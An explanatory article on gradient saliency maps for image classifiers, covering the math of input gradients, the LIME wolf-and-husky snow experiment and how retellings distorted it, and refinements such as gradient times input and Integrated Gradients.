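# Gradient-based saliency maps for image classifiers, and how they reveal dataset biases such as snow in wolf pictures

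## How a classifier's gradient becomes a saliency map

A saliency map is a picture that shows how much each pixel or region of an image matters to a classifier's output for one class. Researchers use such maps to check what a classifier relies on, which may be the animal in a photograph or something else in the frame. The oldest kind for deep neural networks shows the derivative of the class's output with respect to each pixel, which is how fast the output would change if that pixel changed slightly. Pixels with large derivatives appear bright. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) introduced the method for convolutional networks, by then the usual choice for recognising objects in photographs, in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*.

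Accounts of gradient-based saliency maps often mention a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the pictures. This example comes from a 2016 experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier and explained it with LIME, a method that uses no gradients. Whether a gradient map reveals such a fault depends on what the gradient measures.

### Images, scores and probabilities

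A computer stores a photograph as an array of numbers. In an ordinary greyscale image, each pixel is a whole number between 0 (black) and 255 (white). A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so a 224 by 224 pixel image is 150,528 numbers.

An image classifier takes this array and returns a number, called a class score or logit, for each class in a fixed list. The class with the highest score is the prediction. The classifier computes the scores through many layers of arithmetic with millions of adjustable constants, called weights. During training, a program runs labelled pictures through the network, computes a loss (a single number that is large when the outputs disagree with the labels) and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. After training, the weights stay fixed. The network that Simonyan and his co-authors examined had 1,000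 classes and 1.2 million training pictures, and its prediction was wrong for 39.7% of the validation pictures.

A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum over all classes:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

The resulting probabilities are positive and add up to 1, and they depend only on the differences between scores. A wolf score of 1.6 against a husky score of 0 gives a wolf probability of 0.83, and so does 101.6 against 100. This property causes problems for saliency maps, as discussed below.

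### Snow as a spurious cue

Suppose the wolf pictures in a training set come from winter expeditions and the husky pictures from suburban lawns. Snow then correlates with the label "wolf", though it has no real connection to being a wolf. Such a feature is called a spurious cue, and the pattern in how the pictures were collected that makes it predictive is a dataset bias. Training lowers the loss using any feature that helps, so if a white background separates the two labels more easily than muzzle shape does, the network may well end up computing something close to "amount of white at the bottom of the picture".

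The usual safeguard is to set some pictures aside before training and measure accuracy on those. This detects memorisation but not dataset bias, because the held-out pictures normally come from the same collection and also show wolves in snow. A classifier that relies on snow to identify wolves therefore still scores well.

Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, retell a non-image example from medicine. A system for predicting the risk of death from pneumonia rated asthmatic patients with heart problems as safer than healthy people. These patients did survive more often in the data, because hospitals kept them under strict supervision. A doctor who knew of the rule would have rejected it at once, but a test on more patients from the same hospitals would have confirmed it.

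Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, measured the effect in images with a planted cue, a spurious cue that the experimenter adds so that the right answer is known. He trained two small networks to tell cats from cars, using 300 photographs of each. For one network, he first put a white five-by-five-pixel square in the top left corner of every car picture.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on clean test pictures | Accuracy on marked test pictures |
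|---|---|---|
| without the square | 86.5% | 83.5% |
| square on every car | 63.0% | 98.0% |

Anyone who had only the marked test pictures would have judged the second network far better. This is a toy demonstration with tiny pictures and one network of each kind, and the book's preface says a language model wrote most of the text. But the logic does not depend on the size of the network. Accuracy on pictures that share the bias cannot show whether the classifier uses the cue, but a method that examines how the classifier computes its score might.

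### From a linear model to a derivative

Simonyan and colleagues set out to rank the pixels of an image I₀ by their influence on a trained network's score S_c(I₀) for a class c.

They start from a case in which the answer is obvious. Write the image as one long list of numbers, and let the score be a weighted sum of them plus a constant:

S_c(I) = w_c · I + b_c

The dot means multiplying each number in the image by its own weight and adding up the results. In such a linear model, the size of a weight measures the importance of its pixel. In every image, changing a pixel with weight 4 changes the score four times as much as changing a pixel with weight 1 by the same amount.

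A deep network is far from linear, and a pixel that matters in one image may have no effect in the next. Close to the given image, however, a first-order Taylor approximation replaces the complicated function with a linear one, just as a tangent replaces a curve near one point:

S_c(I) ≈ w · I + b, with w = ∂S_c/∂I at I = I₀

Here w, the input gradient, is the list of derivatives of the class score with respect to every number in the image, and b is the constant that makes both sides equal at I₀. The input gradient has the same role as the fixed weights in the linear model, except that each image has its own.

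What remains is to turn w into a picture. A greyscale image has one derivative per pixel, and the map shows its absolute value. A colour image has three, and Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest absolute value among them:

M(i, j) = max over red, green, blue of |w(i, j, colour)|

Each pixel in the saliency map gets the largest absolute value among the derivatives of the class score with respect to its red, green and blue values. A pixel with derivatives of 0.2, −0.9 and 0.5 therefore gets 0.9. Because the sign is dropped, the map doesn't show whether more green would raise or lower the score. The maps printed in "Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" are averages over ten cropped and mirrored versions of each picture. The method requires a network trained on labelled pictures, but no outlines or boxes drawn by people.

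### The backward pass

Backpropagation computes the derivatives of the class score with respect to all 150,528 numbers in the image in a single backward pass, applying the chain rule layer by layer. Finding them by brute force would require changing each number slightly and rerunning the network each time to measure the change in the score. The backward pass starts with a derivative of 1 for the chosen class score and 0 for all the others. Each layer then converts the derivatives of the chosen score with respect to its outputs into derivatives with respect to its inputs. The networks of that period consist mostly of three kinds of layer.

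A convolution slides a small grid of weights over its input, and each output is the weighted sum of one patch. In one dimension, with weights k₁, k₂, k₃, the output at position i is k₁x(i−1) + k₂x(i) + k₃x(i+1). The input x(i) therefore contributes to three outputs, with weight k₃ in the one to its left, k₂ in the one at its own position and k₁ in the one to its right. If g(i) is the derivative of the class score with respect to output i, the derivative with respect to x(i) is k₃g(i−1) + k₂g(i) + k₁g(i+1). This is again a convolution, with the weights in reverse order. In general, the backward pass through a convolution is a convolution with the flipped grid. In a fully connected layer, where each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, the derivative for each input is a sum of the derivatives for all the outputs, weighted by that input's weight in each output.

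The ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Its slope is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so on the way back it acts as a gate that lets a derivative through wherever the input was positive in the forward run and blocks it elsewhere. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* has a small numerical case. The inputs to the layer are 1, 0, −1 and −10, and the derivatives that arrive from above are 0.4, 1.1, −0.5 and −0.1. What leaves the layer is 0.4, 0, 0 and 0. (At exactly zero the function has a kink and no derivative, and the convention is to block.)

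Max-pooling shrinks the array by keeping only the largest number in each small window. Changing any other number doesn't affect the output as long as that number stays below the maximum, so the largest number's position receives the whole derivative and the rest receive zero. If a window holds 3, 7, 2 and 5 and the derivative from the next layer is 0.6, the position of the 7 receives 0.6.

The gates and the pooling choices make the map specific to one image, since each image opens a different set of gates. They also determine how far the Taylor approximation can be trusted. A network made only of the layers described here is piecewise linear, so the approximation is exact until a change in the picture flips a gate or moves a maximum, after which it can be badly off.

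Training uses the same algorithm for another purpose. In training, the sweep starts from the loss, and the program uses the derivatives with respect to the weights to change the weights while the pictures stay the same. For a saliency map, the sweep starts from one class score and continues down to the pixels. Neither the weights nor the image changes; the program only calculates how changing the image would affect the score. Descriptions of the method sometimes confuse the two. *Saliency Maps*, for example, refers to the gradient of the loss in its text but correctly uses the gradient of the class score in its formula.

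### A wolf classifier with two inputs

A classifier with two inputs is small enough to do by hand. Let s be the brightness of the snow in a picture and a the brightness of the animal, both between 0 and 1, and let the wolf score be

S = 4·ReLU(s) − 4·ReLU(s − 0.5) + a

Take a picture with s = 0.3 and a = 0.4. The first ReLU returns 0.3. The second receives −0.2 and returns 0. The score is 4 × 0.3 − 0 + 0.4 = 1.6. The backward pass runs through the same quantities in the opposite order, from the top of this table to the bottom:

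| Quantity | Value in the forward run | Derivative of S with respect to it |
|---|---|---|
| S | 1.6 | 1 |
| ReLU(s) | 0.3 | 4 |
| ReLU(s − 0.5) | 0 | −4 |
| s − 0.5 | −0.2 | 0 (gate shut) |
| a | 0.4 | 1 |
| s | 0.3 | 4 + 0 = 4 |

The map has two "pixels", with values of 4 for snow and 1 for the animal. In this case, it correctly highlights the snow, which the classifier mostly relies on. An intervention test, which changes the suspected cue and measures the effect, confirms this. Removing the snow (s = 0) lowers the score from 1.6 to 0.4.

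The linear approximation at this picture is S ≈ 4s + a. For s = 0.4 it predicts 2.0, and the true score is 2.0. For s = 0.6 it predicts 2.8, while the true score is 2.4, because the second gate has opened at 0.5 and the snow term has stopped growing. (Beyond that point the snow derivative is zero, a defect called saturation that later methods try to repair.)

### Why the score and not the probability

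Researchers used gradients to explain individual predictions before the method was applied to deep networks. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) defined an "explanation vector" for two-class problems as the gradient of the positive class's probability at the example being explained. The sign of each entry shows whether the prediction would rise or fall if that feature increased slightly, and the absolute value shows by how much. They tested the method on a classifier that predicted from a compound's chemical structure whether it causes mutations. Of ten molecular fragments that chemists already knew to be harmful, nine had positive gradients.

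Simonyan and colleagues cite this work as a similar technique, but they differentiate the class score instead. They explain why elsewhere in the article, where they use gradients to generate an artificial image that is as typical as possible of a class. A class's probability can rise because its own score rises or because the scores of other classes fall, and they wanted the image to depend only on the class in question. They also tried using the probability, but the resulting images were visually weak. The article also uses the score for saliency maps, without repeating the explanation.

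The algebra shows what the choice amounts to. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out the derivative of the softmax for any number of classes. With only wolf and husky, and P for the probability of wolf, it reduces to

∂P/∂x = P(1 − P) · (∂S_wolf/∂x − ∂S_husky/∂x)

The factor in front, P(1 − P), is 0.25 when the classifier is undecided. At P = 0.99 it is 0.0099, about 25 times smaller, and it keeps shrinking as confidence grows. The gradient of the probability therefore nearly vanishes for the pictures that a biased classifier labels most confidently. Baehrens and colleagues had already noted that the gradient yields no meaningful explanation where the probability is flat. Within one picture the factor does little harm, since it multiplies every pixel equally and brightening the whole map undoes it. It matters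 when one compares or averages maps from several pictures.

The bracket gives a reason not to use the score. If the husky score contains exactly the same snow term as the wolf score, perhaps because snow appears with both animals in the collection, more snow raises both scores equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. A map of the wolf score still shows 4 for snow and 1 for the animal, so it marks as most important an input that has no influence on the choice between the classes. Similarly, a positive gradient means that brightening the pixel raises the score, but whether the probability also rises depends on the rival classes. The common reading of a positive gradient as a rise in predicted probability, found in *Saliency Maps* among other places, therefore needs care.

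Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, push this to its limit. Take any function g of the image and add it to all the class scores. Every probability, every prediction and the training loss remain the same, while the gradient of each score changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything at all. Two networks that agree on every picture can therefore have quite different saliency maps. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) carries this out on an image classifier. It describes an alteration that ties all the scores to one corner of the last pooling layer and leaves the probabilities alone. Heat maps that should have located a soccer ball then came out wrong when they started from the score, and stayed as they were when they started from the probability. (The maps were of the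 Grad-CAM type, a coarser relative of the input gradient.)

Adding the same function of the image to every class score can change the gradients without changing the probabilities. Nobody does this by accident, but ordinary training does not rule it out, because the loss depends only on the probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret conjecture that the gradients of normal networks still look orderly because the class scores also act as an implicit model of what pictures of each class look like. The gradient of the wolf score would then point towards pictures that are more typical of the wolf class. In their experiments, the gradient maps became more structured when training improved this implicit model and less structured when training worsened it. If the conjecture holds for ordinary networks, bright snow in a wolf map may mean only that snow is typical of the wolf pictures, not necessarily that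 the classifier uses snow to tell wolves from huskies.

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) notes that most methods use scores, but that the choice between scores and probabilities "remains debated". Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, except for methods whose gradients tend to vanish. The plain input gradient seems to fall under this exception when the prediction is confident. For a two-class problem such as wolf against husky, the formula above shows that differentiating the difference between the two scores avoids this problem. Doing so keeps the bracket and drops the factor, so the map does not vanish when the prediction is confident, and any term common to both scores cancels.

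### What a bright pixel means

A bright pixel in this kind of map means that a small change in at least one of its colour values, with all other pixels held fixed, would change the class score by a comparatively large amount. Simonyan and colleagues describe these as the pixels that need to be changed least to affect the score most. Many interpretations of the maps go beyond this narrow definition.

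A pixel's brightness in the saliency map does not measure how much of the score that pixel supplied, which is called its attribution. In the two-input classifier, a picture with s = 0.05 and a = 0.9 has hardly any snow. Its score is 1.1, of which the snow supplies 0.2 and the animal 0.9. The derivatives are still 4 and 1, so the map still marks the snow. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016) makes the general point with squared derivatives, which add up to the squared length of the gradient and not to the score. This sum has no direct relation to the amount of evidence for the class. In the example, it is 17 for the picture with a score of 1.6, the picture with a score of 1.1, and an almost black picture with a score near zero.

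A pixel can be bright because something is missing there. Baehrens and colleagues applied their explanation vectors to handwritten digits and found that, for a "two", the vector highlighted blank areas where added strokes would have turned it into an "eight". Samek and colleagues argue that the same can happen in a photograph of a rooster partly hidden by yellow flowers. Changing the flowers to restore the hidden parts of the bird would raise the rooster score, so a gradient map can be bright on the flowers, although they are no evidence of a rooster. In a separate test on 5,040 photographs, they replaced small patches with random values, brightest patch first, and measured how the score changed. The score fell more slowly when they ordered the patches by the gradient map than when they used a method that divides the score itself among the pixels.

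This can both help and hinder the search for dataset bias. In the experiment with the white square, Birchfield also located the brightest point in each of the biased network's maps. It lay inside the square in 96% of the marked test pictures, and in the same corner in 56% of the clean pictures, which had no square. The gradient was large there because adding a square would affect the network's output. Someone who knew about the square would take this as confirmation, but anyone else would see a bright patch on an ordinary piece of background and have little idea what to make of it.

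The map also shows only where the score is sensitive to the image, not which visual property it depends on. If a snowfield is bright in the map, the score could depend on the snow's whiteness, its texture or the animal's outline against it. The bright areas are also usually too scattered to match to a nameable part of the image. *SmoothGrad* (2017) describes raw gradient maps as visually noisy, and their match with the regions a person would call meaningful as "rough at best".

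"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" (2013) used saliency maps to locate objects in pictures with a network trained only on image labels. The method took the brightest 5% of pixels as a sample of the object and the dimmest 30% as a sample of the background, and fitted a colour model to each. Because the map might highlight only the object's most distinctive part, a standard segmentation algorithm then extended the object over areas of similar colour. The largest connected region gave the bounding box. In the localisation contest of the 2013 ImageNet challenge, with five guesses per picture, this method had an error of 46.4%. The winner, which was trained on object positions, had an error of 29.9%. The same research group's entry from the year before was also trained on object positions and had an error of 50.0% on the same pictures.

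This result is respectable evidence that the gradient carries information about where things are. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, the degree to which a map reflects what the model uses, because the contest scored the boxes against the outline of the object. If a network had recognised wolves by the snow around them and the map had correctly marked the snow, the contest would have counted that as an error.

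## The wolf and husky experiment of 2016

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method that explains single predictions of any classifier by hiding parts of the input. The last experiment in the paper tested whether explanations help people notice that a classifier has learned a pattern that is an accident of data collection. The researchers needed a classifier with a known fault, so they deliberately made a flawed one that distinguished wolves from huskies.

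### A deliberately bad classifier

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin chose 20 photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They ran each photograph through Inception, an image network that Google had already trained, and kept the output of its first max-pooling layer. They then trained only a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability, to separate wolves from huskies using those outputs. A layer so close to the pixels responds mostly to edges and patches of colour, so the regression would probably have had little information about muzzles or ears even without the snow.

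On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise. The animal's colour, position and pose made no difference. The researchers say that they trained this bad classifier intentionally.

The authors planted snow as a cue by selecting photographs, not by editing them. They report no accuracy figure and no intervention test, such as painting over the snow. The evidence that the classifier relied on snow is the pattern of its predictions on the 60 pictures and how the authors chose the training set. This evidence is strong, though "snow" is shorthand, since any light background at the bottom of a picture had the same effect.

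### How LIME explains a prediction

LIME needs no access to the inside of the classifier. It works with altered copies of the picture and the classifier's output for each:

1. A segmentation algorithm divides the picture into superpixels, which are patches of adjoining pixels with similar colours.
2. LIME makes many copies of the picture and greys out a random selection of superpixels in each. A list of ones and zeros, z′, records which superpixels are still visible in a copy z.
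3. The classifier computes the probability of the class, f(z), for every copy.
4. LIME fits a linear model that predicts these probabilities from the ones and zeros. Copies close to the original picture x count more in the fit.

The fit looks for the list of weights w, one per superpixel, that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − w · z′)², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly a copy loses influence as that distance grows. At most K weights can be nonzero, because a person can't take in hundreds of them. The Lasso first selects K superpixels, and ordinary least squares then sets their weights. The explanation shows the superpixels with positive weights and greys out the rest. For the husky that the classifier took for a wolf, the superpixels shown were mostly snow.

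Both LIME and the input gradient approximate the classifier with a linear model near one picture. But the gradient describes infinitely small changes to single pixels, while LIME removes whole regions. The two can disagree completely, as the two-input wolf classifier from the previous section shows. Its score was

S = 4·ReLU(s) − 4·ReLU(s − 0.5) + a

for snow brightness s and animal brightness a. Take a picture with s = 0.8 and a = 0.4, which has a score of 2.4. The gradient is 0 for snow and 1 for the animal, because the snow term stops growing at 0.5. Now treat the snow and the animal as one superpixel each, and hide them by painting them black. The score falls to 0.4 without the snow, to 2.0 without the animal and to 0 without either. A linear model with a weight of 2.0 for snow and 0.4 for the animal fits all four scores exactly. (LIME would fit the probability. The score keeps the arithmetic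 short.)

In this picture LIME finds the snow and the gradient misses it. The result depends on the paint, however:

| Method | Snow | Animal |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0 | 1 |
| LIME, black mask (0) | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| LIME, mid-grey mask (0.5) | 0 | −0.1 |
| LIME, each region's own mean colour | 0 | 0 |

A grey mask leaves the snow region bright enough to contribute its full share of the score, so hiding the snow appears to have no effect. Filling a uniform region with its mean colour leaves it unchanged.

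The 2016 paper describes hidden superpixels as greyed out, but *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) reports that LIME fills each one with its own mean colour, so hidden snow becomes an off-white mosaic that still looks like snow. Sokol and Flach ran a standard Inception network on the husky picture, and it predicted "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. When they hid everything except the most important superpixel, the probability was still 77% with mean colours, but it fell to 9% with black, which made "Siberian husky" the top prediction. They conclude that the importance of snow in the 2016 explanation is in doubt.

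This does not refute the 2016 result. Sokol and Flach tested an ordinary network, not the classifier that Ribeiro and his co-authors had built, and there was no particular reason to expect that network to depend on snow. A mask that fails to remove the snow would also push the snow's weight towards zero, which better explains why LIME would miss a cue than why it would report one.

Their test also shows a second weakness, this one in LIME's linear model. LIME gave the two most important superpixels weights of about 0.4 and 0.3. But the probability was already 77% with only the first visible, and showing the second as well raised it by only four percentage points. Neighbouring patches of one dog contain much of the same information, and a sum of separate weights can't account for that overlap.

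A gradient map is faster to compute because it needs only a single backward pass, whereas LIME took around ten minutes to explain one Inception prediction in 2016. But LIME also works for classifiers that have no usable derivatives, and it marks regions a person can usually name. It is less suited to cues that aren't confined to particular regions. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no selection of superpixels can explain. The same would be true of a wolf classifier that used the overall tint of winter light.

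### The objection to gradients

Ribeiro and colleagues object that gradient values are hard to interpret, particularly for confident predictions, where the gradient is near zero. They cite Baehrens and colleagues, who differentiate the probability P. The objection is correct for that kind of gradient, which contains the factor P(1 − P) and so shrinks as P approaches 0 or 1.

Simonyan and colleagues differentiate the class score, which doesn't have this factor. A class score can also have flat stretches, as in the snow example at 0.8, but they come from the shape of the score and not from confidence as such. The objection therefore doesn't apply directly to the usual gradient saliency map. Another complaint in the paper does apply, which is that a person can't read an explanation with thousands of non-zero weights. The input gradient of a photograph usually has far more.

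The paper also compares LIME with a gradient method on product reviews. The authors trained classifiers that used at most ten features per review, so that they knew which features mattered, and counted how many of these each method recovered. LIME recovered more than 90%, and the gradient method recovered far fewer. However, the gradient method used the gradient of a smooth approximation of the classifier rather than of the classifier itself, and the authors suggest that the difficulty of the approximation explains the low result. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about backpropagation and none about saliency maps of photographs.

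A gradient map of the wolf classifier was possible, since both the early Inception layers and the logistic regression are differentiable, but the 2016 paper does not include one. Other researchers later tried gradient maps on a similar task, with mixed results.

### What the 27 students noticed

The participants were 27 graduate students who had all taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten test pictures with the classifier's predictions and no explanations. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier had labelled one wolf without snow "husky" and one husky in snow "wolf". The students were asked whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same ten pictures with LIME explanations and answered the questions again.

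Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow, the background or something equivalent as a feature the classifier might be using.

| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

At least 13 of the 15 students who had not mentioned snow did so after seeing the explanations. This is unlikely to be due to chance, because if the second viewing had no effect, students who changed their answer would be as likely to drop snow as to add it. Even with the least favourable split that fits the totals (15 added it and 2 dropped it), the probability of a difference this large would be about 0.002. For the change in trust, the same calculation gives a probability between 0.016 and 0.09, depending on how many students moved in each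 direction, which the paper does not report.

The lack of a control group is a more serious problem than chance, because the table cannot separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of looking twice. Students who see the same ten pictures and answer the same questions again have more time to spot the pattern, and may also guess that the experimenters expect a different answer. A second group that saw the pictures twice without explanations would have measured this. Showing explanations of a sound classifier would also have helped, because the drop in trust might partly reflect a general unease about seeing what any classifier uses. The paper acknowledges only that its sample is small.

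Before the students saw any explanations, 17 of the 27 already did not trust the classifier and 12 had thought of snow. Both wrong predictions pointed to snow, and students trained in machine learning know to look for such patterns. Those who mentioned snow also speculated about other patterns at that stage, so for them the explanations narrowed down existing guesses, which is useful but easier than discovering a fault nobody has thought of.

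The snow was also an easy cue to notice, because it was the only one, covered much of the picture, lay outside the animal and has a familiar name. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) makes a similar criticism, calling the scenario very simple and the bias obvious, and doubts that the result carries over to deep networks with many classes. Faint or unfamiliar cues that the user doesn't already suspect are a harder test.

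*Why Should I Trust You?* does report a bias that nobody planted, but in a text classifier. The authors trained it on a well-known collection of newsgroup messages to tell those about Christianity from those about atheism. It classified 94% of the held-out messages correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the two subjects, which the authors collected separately, accuracy was only 57.3%. After they removed many of the misleading words by hand and retrained the classifier, accuracy fell to 88.6% on the newsgroup messages and rose to 69.0% on the web pages.

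They then asked people recruited online, 100 for each version of the test, which of the two classifiers would do better in the real world. Most picked the better one from the explanations, although the worse one was more accurate on held-out messages. LIME did better than a simpler procedure that removed influential words one at a time. This experiment used text rather than pictures, but it is stronger evidence than the wolf experiment that explanations can expose a real accident of data collection.

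### A partial reproduction

van Busschbach (2023), in *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME*, a bachelor thesis at Utrecht University, tried to reproduce the wolf experiment. The original training pictures were not available to him, so he collected 15 photographs of wolves in snow and 15 of huskies without it, and used ten of each for training. He also replaced the Inception features with the raw colour values of the pixels. He did not repeat the test with people.

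His classifier got seven of the ten remaining pictures right. Because these pictures had the same bias, a pure snow detector would have got all ten, so his classifier relied on snow less cleanly than the original. He then used LIME to explain three predictions:

- For a wolf in snow, the explanation marked patches of snow, but also one of the wolf's legs. Most of his wolf pictures had a brown patch in about that place.
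- For a husky in snow, which the classifier took for a wolf, it marked snow at the bottom and another white patch at the top left.
- For a husky without snow, it marked nothing. Every superpixel had a weight of zero.

The explanation was blank because LIME's masking can hide snow but can't add any. The classifier labeled every altered copy of the snowless husky a husky, so there were no differences to fit. A gradient map can react to a missing cue, as it did in Birchfield's pictures without the white square. But this classifier was a logistic regression on raw pixels, which has a linear class score, so its gradient map would have been the same for every picture.

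Explanations of the same picture also varied with the random choice of masks, and changing the mask from grey to black moved the highest weights to a different part of the picture. The snow remained recognisable in every explanation. Van Busschbach concludes that LIME revealed this bias but is too unstable for subtler ones. His thesis used three pictures and one small classifier, so it supports the conclusion about this bias better than the one about subtler biases, though the dependence on mask colour agrees with Sokol and Flach's findings.

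### How retellings changed the experiment

Popular versions of the story often leave out that the researchers built in the fault deliberately. Peter Haas, who worked in robotics at Brown University, told the story in a talk called *The Real Reason to Be Afraid of Artificial Intelligence*, which the Brown University Humanity Centered Robotics Initiative (2018) publicised. According to the transcript on Amara, a subtitling site, he said that the researchers "had no idea this was happening" until they rewrote the algorithm to explain itself. In fact, they had planned it, and LIME does not change the classifier's algorithm. Haas used the story to argue that developers do not know what their systems are doing, but a deliberate fault is poor evidence for that.

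Even a University of California, Irvine page about a talk by Sameer Singh, one of the paper's authors, omits the intention. It reports that one of his students took a few hours to build a wolf and dog classifier that "seemed to work—at first".

Academic papers that retell the experiment tend to misdescribe the classifier. *A survey of Identification and mitigation of Machine Learning algorithmic biases* (Risser, Picard and colleagues, 2022) cites it as an example of data that inadvertently teach a model biased decisions, and says that the researchers "trained a neural network", which used snow despite its "reasonable accuracy". Ribeiro and colleagues actually trained a logistic regression, and their paper gives no accuracy for it. The classifier was right on eight of the ten pictures in the test with students, but the researchers had put that set together themselves. Their own wording may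 have encouraged the mistake, because they call the classifier "the neural network" when they discuss the students' answers.

The features came from Inception's first max-pooling layer, not its first softmax layer as van Busschbach says. The error matters because Inception's classes include wolves and several kinds of sled dog, so a classifier built on the softmax probabilities for those classes would hardly have needed the snow.

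The experiment seems to have become linked with gradient maps more by association than by any explicit claim. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), a review of methods that use a network's internal workings, mentions the case in its introduction as a "trained network" that behaved like Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner. A reader could easily assume that a gradient exposed the snow, though the review doesn't say so and LIME treats the classifier as a black box. Wolfram's *Neural Network Sensitivity Map* tells a similar story as a hypothetical, without a source, to introduce maps made by covering parts of a picture. These maps use neither LIME nor gradients.

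Without these changes, the experiment supports only the narrower claim that LIME can mark a conspicuous region of the background when a classifier depends on it, and that people with some training in machine learning who see the result will mostly name the cue and mostly distrust the classifier. It is uncertain how much of the change in their answers came from the explanations, because no participant looked at the pictures twice without them.

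## Five ways to improve on the raw gradient

The input gradient can be zero for the cue that produced most of the score, as it was for bright snow in the two-input wolf classifier:

S = 4·ReLU(s) − 4·ReLU(s − 0.5) + a

The example from here on is a picture with snow brightness s = 0.9 and animal brightness a = 0.4. The snow contributes 2.0 of the picture's score of 2.4, but the derivative of the score is 4 − 4 = 0 with respect to s and 1 with respect to a.

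### Saturation

This happens because the snow term saturates, staying flat beyond s = 0.5. The maps may therefore fail to highlight snow in the pictures that contain the most of it, which makes dataset bias harder to find.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines a requirement called sensitivity. If a picture and a baseline image (the reference against which a method measures contributions) differ in one input and have different scores, that input must receive a nonzero attribution. The paper shows that the gradient violates this requirement for f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although f is 1 there and 0 at the baseline x = 0.

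Saturation also arises when either of two cues is sufficient. *Saliency Maps* describes an output that rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, and then stays at 1. If the snow on the left of the animal and the snow on the right each contribute 1, both derivatives are zero. An intervention test that removes one patch at a time also misses the dependence on snow, because the other patch keeps the output at 1. The test has to remove both patches together to detect it.

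The five methods below all start from gradients, but only Integrated Gradients directly addresses saturation. The others mainly change how the map looks or what its values mean.

### Gradient times input

The simplest change is to multiply each derivative by the value of its pixel:

A_i = x_i · ∂S_c/∂x_i

In a linear model, the gradient times the input is exactly what a pixel adds to the score, its weight times its value. Multiplying by the input therefore turns a sensitivity into something like an attribution, and it takes one multiplication per pixel after the usual backward pass.

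For the snowy picture, gradient times input gives 0.9 × 0 = 0 for the snow and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for the animal. These add up to 0.4, which is 2.0 less than the score. The missing 2.0 is the constant in the linear approximation at this picture, S = 0·s + 1·a + 2.0. Gradient times input doesn't distribute this constant between the snow and the animal, so it can't repair saturation. With less snow, at s = 0.3, the constant is zero and the method gives 1.2 for the snow and 0.4 for the animal, which add up to the whole score of 1.6.

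The maps usually look sharper than plain gradient maps, but *SmoothGrad* cautions that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph. A black-white edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the product even if the gradient has none there. Pixels with the value 0 also vanish from the map, so if 0 stands for black, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier recognises the ball.

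In pictures of wolves in snow, the multiplication has the opposite effect and exaggerates the snow. If a snow pixel of brightness 0.9 and a fur pixel of brightness 0.1 have the same derivative, the snow pixel comes out nine times as bright in the map simply because snow is white. Which colours gain from the multiplication depends on the preprocessing. Many networks receive pixel values from which the average colour of the training pictures has been subtracted, as in the benchmark by Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), *Does Explainability Transfer?*. Zero then stands for a medium grey, so grey pixels vanish instead of black ones.

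### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and his co-authors solve the saturation problem by collecting gradients on the way from a baseline image x′ to the actual picture x. Somewhere on that way the snow is still faint enough for its derivative to be nonzero. The attribution of pixel i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂S_c/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In practice a program replaces the integral with an average:

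1. Choose a baseline, usually a black picture.
2. Make a series of m pictures that blend from the baseline to the photograph in equal steps. With a black baseline, this is the photograph at increasing brightness.
3. Compute the input gradient of the class score for each picture in the series.
4. Average the gradients and multiply each pixel's average by the difference between its value in the photograph and in the baseline.

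In the example, the blended pictures have snow of brightness 0.9α and an animal of brightness 0.4α. The snow derivative is 4 for the first 55.6% of the way, while 0.9α is below 0.5, and 0 after that. Its average is therefore 2.22, and multiplying this by the snow's full brightness of 0.9 gives 2.0. The animal's derivative is 1 throughout, so multiplying it by the animal's full brightness of 0.4 gives 0.4. These values match the intervention test, where removing the snow lowers the score by 2.0 points and removing the animal lowers it by 0.4.

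The attributions add up to 2.4, the difference between the score of the photograph and that of the black picture. This always holds, and the name for it is completeness:

Σ_i IG_i = S_c(x) − S_c(x′)

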